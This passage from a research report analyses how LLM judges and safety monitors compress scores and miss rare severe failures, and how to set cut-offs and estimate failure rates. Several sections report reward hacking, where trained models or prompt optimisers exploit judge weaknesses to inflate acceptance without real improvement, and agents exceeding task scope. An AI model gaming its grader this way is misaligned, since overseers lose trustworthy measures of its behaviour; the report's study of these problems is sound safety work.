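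The judge rarely missed an answer that the physicians considered unsafe. In a second sample, chosen to include more unsafe answers, it flagged all six that most of the physicians called unsafe, but also 45% of those they called safe. A judge that flagged 45% of answers at random would catch all six less than 1% of the time, so this one did respond to real differences. But with only six cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from 61% to 100%.

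The result depended on which model was the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3,534 of the same responses using the same rubric. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 of these that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano did not. Two physicians then reviewed a sample that included many of these disagreements, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could judge. (Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings as unreliable.) Sonnet's recall is unknown because the sample designed to measure it included only one unsafe answer that Sonnet had scored.

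Harsh grading also appears in other fields. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares nine LLMs with people who rated online comments for hate speech, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports that LLMs were too critical of Chinese-to-English translations. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, 11 of the 12 judges scored below the human average. The harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000.

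Overall strictness therefore depends on the judge and the task. It is also a poor guide to how a judge scores the worst outputs, since Sunkavalli's mostly harsh judges still appeared to overrate the weakest essays.

### Does the penalty grow with the severity?

Machine translation is a good place to look for an answer, because its evaluators have long marked individual errors and weighted them by severity. *LQM* (2026) uses a common set of weights in which a minor error counts 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 25:

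score = 100 × (1 − total weight of errors / number of words), with a minimum of 0

A 100-word translation with one critical error scores 75. Even if a grader finds the error, labeling it major raises the score to 95, and labeling it minor raises it to 99. The penalty also shrinks as the translation gets longer, so one critical error in a 500-word translation lowers the score by only five points even with the right label. An operator who wants to catch critical errors has to look at the labels as well as the total.

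*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) tested how well LLMs detect such errors. Professional linguists marked the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations and rated their severity from 1 to 5. The next table compares recall for all errors with recall for major errors (rated 4 or 5). The models received the same instructions and two worked examples, and the last row merges the reports of the three models above it.

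| Evaluator | All errors found | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 67.8% |
| All three models combined | 60.3% | 82.0% |

Every model tested on these translations found a larger share of the major errors than of all errors, and so did the human expert. The pattern held for four of five other language pairs. The exception was English-to-Chinese, where GPT-5.4 found 58.9% of the major errors and 61.5% of all errors.

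These figures count an error as found whatever severity the model gave it, so they don't measure the penalty. Popov and colleagues report that LLMs substantially underrate major errors, but that human experts do too. Some of this must be regression to the mean, which affects a second expert as well as a model.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *JuICE* (2026), LLM judges looked for cultural and linguistic mistakes in longer texts. The six best judges found between 36% and 72% of plain linguistic errors, but only 19% to 31% of cases of missing essential cultural context. Earlier work that Ghafouri cites also found that judges were close to chance at noticing omissions from clinical notes. Judges may therefore miss a severe failure because they are poor at detecting that kind of error, regardless of its severity.

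The most direct test of the penalty is small and involves harmless mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students and several LLMs rate image descriptions in Chinese from 0 to 100. Each description had one error in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. It differed from a correct description by a single character, so differences in style or length could not explain the scores. The raters compared the descriptions either with the image or with a correct description in text.

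People considered a wrong clothing type the mildest error and a wrong gender the worst. These averages follow from the published statistical estimates:

| Rater and material | Wrong clothing type | Wrong gender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the image | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, with the image | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| People, text only | 59 | 26 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 87 | 70 | 17 |

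When GPT-4o saw only text, it scored the mildest error 28 points higher than people did and the worst error 44 points higher. When it also saw the image, those gaps fell to 5 and 11 points. The two DeepSeek models in the test, which saw only text, scored the worst error about 24 points below the mildest, while people scored it 34 points below.

This is consistent with a penalty that grows too slowly, although part of the gap comes from disagreement about which errors matter. People scored a wrong colour about 21 points below a wrong clothing type, while the models scored it only 6 to 9 points lower. The main experiment used only eight images, the models are from 2024 and 2025, and an error such as a wrong shirt colour is harmless. The results show that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be for a dangerous output from a current model.

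*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a larger study of factual errors, makes a similar claim on less direct evidence. It had LLM judges rate errors from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention) and concludes that the judges compress the severe end of the scale. Its main evidence is that 33.5% of the judges' 2s (moderate error) were too high, compared with 13.7% of human raters' 2s.

Overstating moderate errors is the opposite of leniency, though it could bring their scores closer to those of severe errors. Showing that judges underrate severe errors would require comparing judge and human scores on the errors that people rated 3.5 or 4. Wang also summarised how quickly errors became rarer as severity rose for each of 15 models whose answers people had rated. The summaries based on judge scores and on human scores ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89.

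For harmful content, the available tests measure whether graders detect harm better than they measure how heavily graders penalize it. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses an LLM to rate the harm in AI counselling replies from 1 to 5. On 100 dialogues, the LLM flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that experts called harmful. But the experts only judged whether each reply was harmful, and any rating of 2 or more counted as a flag, so a grader that gave every harmful reply a 2 would have had perfect recall.

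Agreement among LLMs doesn't show that their ratings match human judgment. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), several large models' harmfulness ratings agreed with one another but not with those of students or experts.

### The form of the claim that holds up

Little evidence suggests that graders are more likely to miss a failure because it is severe. In the medical and translation tests, graders were usually better at detecting the more serious errors. The strongest contrary case is MedGemma, which missed four overdoses that the other five judges caught. Apollo Research's test of coding-agent monitors doesn't support the claim, because some models underrated severe violations while others leaned toward high severity.

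General leniency is well established for some uses, especially judging whether a computer-use agent has finished its task. A developer who uses a lenient judge there will also accept some severe failures. But GPT-5.4-nano's medical verdicts were too strict, so making every grader stricter by default would be a mistake.

The claim that graders' penalties grow too slowly as failures become more severe is plausible but poorly tested. It fits the score compression found in essay grading, and the image-description study found the problem directly. This fault would matter most where the operator acts only on scores below a threshold. Ghafouri's judges gave only pass/fail verdicts, which could not reveal it. A better test would plant errors of increasing harm and compare the graders' scores with expert scores on the same numerical scale.

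## What does compression do to the detection of rare catastrophic outputs?

Compression can hide every catastrophic output or none of them, depending on how the operator uses the scores. It does the most harm when the operator acts only on scores below a fixed threshold and the grader rarely scores that low. If the operator instead reviews the lowest-scoring outputs, detection depends on how well the grader ranks them. Averages hide rare disasters even when the grader is perfect. In training, compressing all scores evenly does little damage, but grading the worst outputs more leniently than the rest can make a dangerous model look better than a safe one.

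### A fixed cut-off

If a grader gives the worst outputs a 2, as grader B does, an operator who blocks only outputs scored 1 will block nothing. A cut-off well above the compressed scores avoids this. Such a cut-off let the LLM judges in the clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues catch at least 88% of the impaired drawings despite the compression.

The score slope gives a rough idea of how high the cut-off has to be. Suppose a grader's average matches the human average of 4 and its slope is 0.6. A catastrophic output that deserves a 1 is three points below average, so the grader typically puts it 1.8 points below, at 2.2. A cut-off of 2 would usually miss it, but a cut-off of 3 would usually catch it. With a slope of 0.33, like that of the median model in the 1,000-essay study, the typical score would be about 3.0, and the operator would have to set the cut-off among scores that many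 acceptable outputs also receive.

A cut-off can also stop working when the grader changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider and found that the average score shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1000. In the worst case he reports at a pass mark, the share of wrong fails was 56%, and it fell to 10% after he corrected for the grader's overall harshness. An equally large shift toward leniency would instead produce wrong passes, which are the dangerous error for a safety monitor.

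### A cut-off that follows the grader

The operator can flag a fixed share of outputs, such as the lowest-scoring 1%, instead of using a fixed score cutoff. Stretching or squeezing the scores then doesn't change which outputs are flagged, as long as their order stays the same. *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the study of research-level maths, gives some reason to prefer this approach. It found that rewriting the judge's prompt moved the scores up or down the scale, but the rankings under different prompts had correlations above 0.9.

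A simple model shows how much ranking matters. Assume that true quality and grader scores both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations from its own average. If the correlation between them is r, an output of true quality t gets a score of r × t on average, with a scatter of √(1 − r²) around that. The lowest 1% of scores are those below −2.33, so:

chance of a flag = Φ((−2.33 − r × t) / √(1 − r²))

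Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Only about one output in 740 is three or more standard deviations below average. For an output exactly three below, at a correlation of 0.7, the expression in brackets is (−2.33 + 2.1) / 0.714, or −0.32, and the chance of a flag is 38%. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 80%. The spread ratio isn't in the formula, so these chances don't depend on how much the grader compresses its scores.

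The next table compares this approach with a fixed cut-off. In the second column, the operator flags every output the grader scores below the human-score cut-off for the worst 1%, even though the grader's spread ratio is only 0.62. In the other columns, the operator flags a fixed share of outputs, starting with the lowest grader scores.

| Correlation | Fixed cut-off | Lowest 1% flagged | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% flagged |
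|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.5% | 19% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 1.0% | 38% | 74% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |

With the fixed cut-off, all three graders miss about 99% of these outputs. Better ranking doesn't help, because even an accurate grader scores the typical catastrophic output above the cut-off. The operator should notice that something is wrong, since the grader flags only about nine outputs in 100,000 instead of 1,000. Moving the cut-off lets the best grader catch most of the failures. With the weakest grader, whose correlation matches that of the median essay model, the operator would have to review a tenth of all outputs to catch about two-thirds of the catastrophic ones.

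These numbers depend on the model's assumption that the grader is as accurate on catastrophic outputs as on ordinary work, which may be false. The correlation mostly describes how well the grader ranks ordinary work. The grader might do better on catastrophic outputs, as Ghafouri's medical judges did when they caught most of the tenfold overdoses. It might also do worse, and no reasonable cut-off will catch an error that it overlooks completely.

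Ties also limit detection. Grader B, the compressed grader in the earlier example of 100 outputs, gave a 2 to both of the worst outputs and to eighteen better ones. An operator who could review only two outputs would have to pick them at random from those twenty, so each failure would have a 10% chance of being reviewed. Finer scales reduce ties. Gondara and colleagues had judges score about four responses to each prompt and found a tie for the top score in 77–78% of prompts with pass/fail verdicts, 60–66% with a 1–5 scale and 40–47% with a 0–100 scale. These are ties among the best responses, so the rates among the worst could differ.

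Flagging a fixed share also means that the share stays the same however many failures there are. When failures are rare, the lowest-scoring 1% may contain nothing dangerous. If a software fault makes 3% of outputs catastrophic, flagging 1% can catch at most a third of them. A sensible compromise is to set the threshold at the score that marks the lowest 1% of an ordinary sample and keep it there until the grader or its prompt changes, so that the number of flags can rise when outputs get worse.

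### Why averages hide rare disasters

Suppose a grader gives a 3 to the 1% of outputs that deserve a 1 and scores everything else correctly. The average rises by 0.01 × 2, or 0.02 points. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, chance typically moves the average of 1,000 outputs by about 0.03, so the error would be too small to notice in the average.

A better grader would hardly make rare catastrophic outputs easier to detect from the average score. If 1% of a model's outputs deserve a 1 and the rest deserve a 4, the correct average is 3.97, compared with 4.00 for a model that never fails. The failing model would also average 4.00 if 3% of its outputs improved from a 4 to a 5.

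Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deal with this by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

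A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks therefore gets a combined score of 0.99, the same as an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also define separate measures of frequency and severity, which distinguish the two agents and make compression easier to see. If a grader labels the first agent's violations medium, the combined score rises only from 0.990 to 0.995, but average severity falls from 1 to 0.5.

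Other benchmarks report the worst results directly. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) has a model answer each of 60 medical cases ten times. Its Worst@k measure is the lowest of k scores drawn from a case's ten, averaged over the cases. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an agent's single worst run, the mean of its worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that clear a threshold.

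These summaries differ in how much they reveal. The table below uses the earlier example of a model whose outputs deserve a 4 in 99% of cases and a 1 in the rest, and assumes failures occur independently. A model that never failed would get 4.00 in each of the first four rows.

| Summary | Correct scores | Grader gives failures a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.97 | 3.99 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 3.85 | 3.95 |
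| Lowest of ten answers, averaged over cases | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Share of outputs scored 1 | 1% | 0% |

Looking at the worst results stops ordinary outputs from diluting the failures, but it doesn't undo compression. In each of the first four rows, the grader's scores show only a third of the drop. The measure in the last row is the clearest when scores are correct, but it is useless if the grader never gives a 1. A mean of the worst 20% is also too broad for failures that occur once in a hundred outputs, because 95% of the outputs it averages are ordinary.

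Having people decide in advance what counts as severe can protect a count of severe failures. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, including the harm of leaving out a necessary one. The benchmark reports the share of cases with potential for severe harm separately from a severity-weighted quality score. That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A grader can still misread what a model recommended, but it doesn't have to decide how bad a missed diagnosis is.

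Measures of the worst results also pick up the grader's mistakes. If a model's answers are all equally good but the grader's scores scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the lowest of ten scores will be about 0.46 points too low on average. Comparing models with the same grader and the same number of scores per model reduces this problem, but only if the scatter is similar for each model.

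A few cases can also dominate the result. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that measures how much agents speed up software. The benchmark averages results from 498 tasks using a harmonic mean, which gives very low values a large weight. In each submission, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, and for Claude Opus 4.5 a single task made up a third. Because the score depends so heavily on those ten results, someone should check them by hand.

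Wang's *ERRORQUAKE* tries to measure the whole distribution of severity instead. It compares 21 models and looks for pairs with similar error rates but clearly different proportions of severe errors. It reports 85 such pairs using human scores and only 31 using LLM judges, and attributes the difference to compression by the judges. But the figure of 85 is hard to reconcile with the study's design, because people scored only 519 answers from 15 of the models, which form only 105 pairs. Models with equal error rates can still cause unequal harm, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much compression hides that inequality.

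### Training on compressed scores

Training and model selection usually favour whichever behaviour earns the higher average score. If compression is linear, so that every grader score equals a + b × the correct score with b above zero, every average changes by the same formula and their order stays the same. Some training methods cancel this compression completely, including the common method GRPO, which usually subtracts the average score of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. With other methods, compression shrinks the reward differences, so a penalty for moving away from the original model has relatively more influence.

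Uneven compression can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a safe model always earns a 4, and a risky one earns a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3. The risky model's correct average is 3.8, so the safe model ranks higher. If the grader moves every score halfway toward 3, the safe model gets 3.5 and the risky one averages 3.4, so the order is unchanged. But if the grader raises only the 1s, to 2.5, the risky model's average becomes 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 4.25, which is higher than the safe model's 4. Any score above about 1.67 for the failures is enough to reverse the order.

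For rarer failures, even a perfect grader using a 1–5 scale would favor the risky model. If that model scores 1 on the 1% of outputs that fail and 5 on the rest, its average is 4.96, well above the safe model's 4. Reversing that order would require a score below −95 for each failure, which the scale doesn't allow. A developer who thinks that one catastrophe outweighs 99 small improvements therefore needs a separate rule, for example rejecting any model whose rate of severe failures exceeds a limit.

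Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested a similar gamble by training two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so guessing had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance was above half. One LLM judge at its default setting accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer everything. Llama 3.1 8B then gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the answer key set the reward. The judge's fault was leniency in pass/fail verdicts, and wrong trivia answers are not catastrophic, but the incentive was the same as in the example above because the grader penalized failure too little.

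Making the judge stricter caused a different problem. Yue and Vance raised its cut-off until it accepted only 35% of the answers. This required a cut-off of 0.98 because the judge's estimates of correctness clustered so close to 1. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it had given that answer 0.96. It rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including ones that never appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

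By contrast, when a judge mistakenly accepted individual wrong answers, the model mostly memorised them and the errors hardly spread to new questions. Consistent mistakes about one kind of output may therefore do more damage than scattered ones. This suggests that a grader that always passes the same kind of dangerous error is more worrying than one that misses dangerous errors at random, although Yue and Vance didn't test that case.

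Training can also exploit errors that a grader makes from the start. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of *ERRORQUAKE*) trained two small models on school maths problems, with LLM judges providing the reward. In all 11 combinations of model and judge with acceptance records, the judge came to accept more of the model's answers to new problems. Accuracy on those problems never rose by more than four percentage points, and under weak judges it fell sharply. In the worst case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy dropped from 33% to 2%.

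The recipe could improve the larger model, whose accuracy rose by 5.4 points when the reward was based on correct answers. The smaller model made no clear gain even with that reward. Stronger judges were harder to fool, but one still accepted a neatly written solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

An optimiser can find such weaknesses without training the model. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, an automatic prompt optimiser filled the agent's explanations with legal terms that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

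Standard tests of reward models are a poor measure of this danger, because they measure how often the model ranks the better of two responses higher and weight all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or helpful to training, and proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by their expected harm to training. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but their correlation with it was still sometimes weak.

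*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares a standard reward model with one trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The graded version made 282 ranking errors instead of 433, and the average gap by which it preferred the wrong response fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap is evidence of less severe errors only if the gaps on correctly ranked pairs stayed large, because a reward model that squeezed all its scores together would also have smaller gaps.

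### Selecting the highest score

Best-of-N selection generates N candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selection depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, so compression that creates no ties doesn't change which output is kept. The danger comes from bad outputs that receive top scores, like the one grader D overlooked.

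Selecting the highest-scored output from more candidates can make a dangerous choice more likely. Suppose 10% of outputs are dangerous. The grader gives every good output a 4 and most of the dangerous ones a low score, but it fails to detect the danger in one in ten dangerous outputs and gives those a 5. A single random output is dangerous 10% of the time. With four candidates, the selected output is dangerous only about 4% of the time. With 64 candidates, at least one overrated dangerous output is present 47% of the time, and the grader picks it. The mistake would barely change an average over all outputs, because only 1% of them are both dangerous and overrated.

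Gui and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations where the grader's errors are largest on bad outputs. Selection could be worse than picking at random, and this kind of decline occurred even with a grader that ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Such declines were uncommon with real reward models. Across several kinds of task with checkable answers, all the clear failures were in code generation. Hiding the question from the reward model produced a failure in a separate maths test, where accuracy peaked with 4 candidates and was six percentage points lower with 256.

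*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) presents a theory of extreme reward errors. It treats the reward as true value plus an error, and assumes that training penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by occasionally producing hugely overrated outputs. These are so rare that the model's behaviour hardly changes and the penalty stays small, but its outputs are no better than before training.

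"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, and the outputs themselves need not be harmful. The result also doesn't apply to a grader that scores from 1 to 5, because no score on that scale can be wrong by more than four points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so limiting the range of scores protects training in this narrow sense, although it still allows the reversal between the safe and risky models. The two open reward models they tested, which have no fixed scale, appeared to have light tails. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that their errors do too.

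Best-of-N selection is less exposed to this failure than training is. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that selection avoids the severe form when extreme rewards become rare fast enough, because the reward can then grow only slowly with the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues show that when very large errors are more common than that, selection helps at first, but with enough candidates the chosen output is no better on average than a random one.

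## Can a rare failure rate be estimated from an imperfect grader?

Analysts can estimate a rare failure rate with an imperfect grader if its false-alarm rate is well below the failure rate and they have measured both of its error rates on representative outputs. Otherwise, a sample of human labels alone can give a more accurate estimate than simple corrections for the grader's errors. Score compression changes how many failures score below a given cut-off, but the corrections account for this if analysts measure recall at the same cut-off. Measuring recall on severe failures is the hard part because there are so few of them.

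### How rarity changes the arithmetic

Suppose a grader with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3% checks 10,000 outputs. If 1% of the outputs are failures, it flags 85 of the 100 failures and 297 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, so its precision is 22% (85 of 382 flags). If 5% of the outputs are failures, the same grader's precision is 60%.

| True failure rate | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision | Flagged rate |
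|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,700 | 240 | 88% | 19.4% |
| 5% | 425 | 285 | 60% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 85 | 297 | 22% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 8 or 9 | 300 | 3% | 3.1% |

Even though the grader misses 15% of failures, the rate it flags is nearly four times the true rate when 1% of outputs fail and about 31 times the true rate when 0.1% do. Misses and false alarms cancel when about 17% of outputs fail. Below that, the grader flags more outputs than actually fail.

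A much better grader has the same problem when failures are rarer still. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest counts views of content that breaks its rules. In its example, 0.1% of views go to such content, and the grader catches 90% of those views and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. About half of its flags are still false, and the measured rate is 90% too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations raising concerns such as psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

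Human reviewers also raise false alarms. In two policy areas at Pinterest, the majority verdict of three reviewers had a false-alarm rate 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, judged against experts' labels. If a failure occurs once in a thousand outputs, a false-alarm rate of that size in the human labels would produce more than ten false alarms for every real case.

### Correcting the count

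Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It starts from the fact that flags come from two sources:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the grader above, a flagged rate of 3.82% becomes (3.82 − 3) / (85 − 3), or 1%, which is correct.

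When failures are common, the correction may barely change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a scanner for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. In a check of 200 skills, the scanner caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. It flagged 26.1% of skills overall, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. But if only 1% of skills were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag about 6.6% of them.

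When failures are rare, the corrected rate is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of outputs fail, and the example grader has a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. If the analyst puts recall at 75%, the corrected rate rises only to 1.14%. If the analyst instead puts the false-alarm rate at 2%, the corrected rate rises to 2.2%, and at 4% it falls below zero. For small errors of equal size, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected rate (1 − true rate) / (true rate) times as much as an error in recall, which is 99 times as much when 1% of outputs fail.

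A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which tests whether language models endorse authoritarian views, computes such intervals by repeatedly resampling both the test prompts and the human-labelled answers used to measure the grader's errors. On realistic prompts, two of the corrected rates were 1.0% (95% interval 0.3% to 2.3%) and 1.9% (0.7% to 3.9%). A test of 1,000 prompts was enough to show that the first rate was low, but not whether it was nearer one in 300 or one in 43.

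### When human labels alone do better

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with a newer method, prediction-powered inference. In the newer method, the analyst measures how far the grader's flagged rate exceeds the human failure rate on an anchor set, then subtracts that difference from the flagged rate on the large set, without estimating recall or the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues prove that this gives a more precise estimate than Rogan–Gladen when both sets are large. A tuned version gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

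The next table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when the true failure rate is 1%. It applies their formulas to 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen outputs and an unlimited number of verdicts from a grader with 85% recall. The margins are approximate because the human-labelled sample would contain only about ten failures.

| Method | False-alarm rate 3% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
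|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.31 | ±0.35 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.08 | ±0.31 |
| Tuned version | ±0.56 | ±0.30 |

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, both simple methods are less precise than using the human labels alone. Even with the best weighting, unlimited grader verdicts improve precision only about as much as collecting 22% more human labels would. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the improvement is equivalent to having about four times as many human labels. A developer who wants to count rare failures should therefore usually work on reducing false alarms first, even if recall falls somewhat. For blocking dangerous outputs, recall may be the higher priority.

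### Where the correction breaks

The correction cannot produce a useful estimate when the grader flags nothing, as happened with the ordering-agent gate that Zhang and colleagues studied. If the grader flags fewer outputs than its false-alarm rate predicts, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Its classifier, which decides whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper make the same point, raised three false alarms on 94 pairs, a rate of 3.2%. With so few errors, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, so a flagged rate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 5%.

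The estimate will also be too low if recall is measured on failures that are easier to detect than real ones. Suppose a grader catches 95% of the obvious failures that researchers plant but only 50% of those that occur in use, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the true failure rate is 1%, correcting the grader's results with the 95% figure gives an estimate of 0.53%. Dobi and colleagues reduce this risk by having people check items from the same sample that produces the estimate. They also warn that the grader may make more mistakes on widely seen or high-risk content, so error rates from a convenient test set may not apply.

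*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an authorised task, treats its correction cautiously for a similar reason. Mechanical checks identify some violations, and a judge reviews the remaining runs but flags too many of them. The benchmark reports the mechanically verified rate as a lower bound and the uncorrected combined rate as its main estimate. It gives the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, because the judge's error rates come from a pilot audit.

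The correction uses one recall for all failures, which is its most serious problem for catastrophic outputs. Suppose 0.9% of a model's outputs are mild failures, which the grader catches 90% of the time, and 0.1% are severe failures, which it catches 40% of the time. The grader's overall recall is 85%. Given that recall and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the correction gives the right total failure rate of 1%. But only 4.7% of the failures the grader catches are severe, compared with 10% of all failures. An analyst who applied the 4.7% share to the corrected total would estimate the severe rate at 0.047%, less than half the true figure.

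A change in the mix of failures can also make a more dangerous model look safer. If a new version still fails on 1% of outputs but half of those failures are severe, the grader's overall recall falls to 65%. An analyst who still assumes 85% would estimate a failure rate of 0.76% and report an improvement, although severe failures had become five times as common. More commonly, graders catch severe failures better than mild ones, and then the estimate would be too high. An analyst can find out which case applies by measuring recall separately at each level of severity.

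### What no misses can prove

Tests of a grader's recall on severe failures often include only a few dozen cases, and the grader may miss none of them. The rule of three then gives an approximate upper limit on the true miss rate, at 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

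A grader that catches all 30 severe failures in a test may still miss up to 10% of such failures, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 severe cases without a miss. If a judge caught all of the 12 most harmful errors in Ghafouri's clinical test, the exact limit would be 22%. These limits apply only to failures like those in the test, and near-copies of one error count for less than independent cases.

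Collecting enough natural cases can be impractical. If severe failures occur once in 10,000 outputs, people would have to read about three million outputs to find 300. Planting failures avoids that work, but planted failures may not be as hard to detect as natural ones.

The rule of three can also put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a grader flags none of 3,000 outputs, its flagged rate is probably below 0.1%. If its recall is known to be 85%, the true failure rate is probably below 0.12%. If its recall is 10%, the bound rises to 1%. If its recall is unknown, there is no useful bound.

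### Testing a model against a limit

Sometimes a developer doesn't need the exact failure rate, only evidence that it is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, design a test for this that allows for the grader's errors. The analyst first uses a small human-labelled set to estimate recall and the false-alarm rate, then converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flags:

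flag limit = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × failure limit

The analyst then lowers the flag limit to allow for chance. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the reduction is 1.645 standard errors:

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/N + L²r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here a is the flag limit, N the number of outputs with only a grader verdict, L the failure limit, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The human-labelled set contains n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable outputs. The model passes if its flagged rate is below the reduced limit.

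Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a failure limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader verdicts. They also tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. The method kept wrongful passes close to the 5% target, and with a good grader it passed safe models more often than a test using human labels alone. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better. None of the practical methods matched a test given the grader's exact error rates, because estimates from the small human-labelled set are less precise.

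Testing against a much lower limit requires far more labels or a better grader. Suppose the limit is 1%, the grader has 85% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate, and the human-labelled set contains ten failures and 990 acceptable outputs. The reduced flag limit is then 2.9%, but even a model that never failed would typically have 3% of its outputs flagged, so it would usually not pass.

Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which using the grader improves on human labels alone. The grader's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.1% when the limit is 1%, the true failure rate is 0.5% and recall is 85%. They warn that the test's approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest exact methods instead. The test assumes one recall for all failures, so passing it provides no separate evidence about severe ones. A developer could run it on severe failures alone, but would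 need enough severe cases in the human-labelled set.

### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

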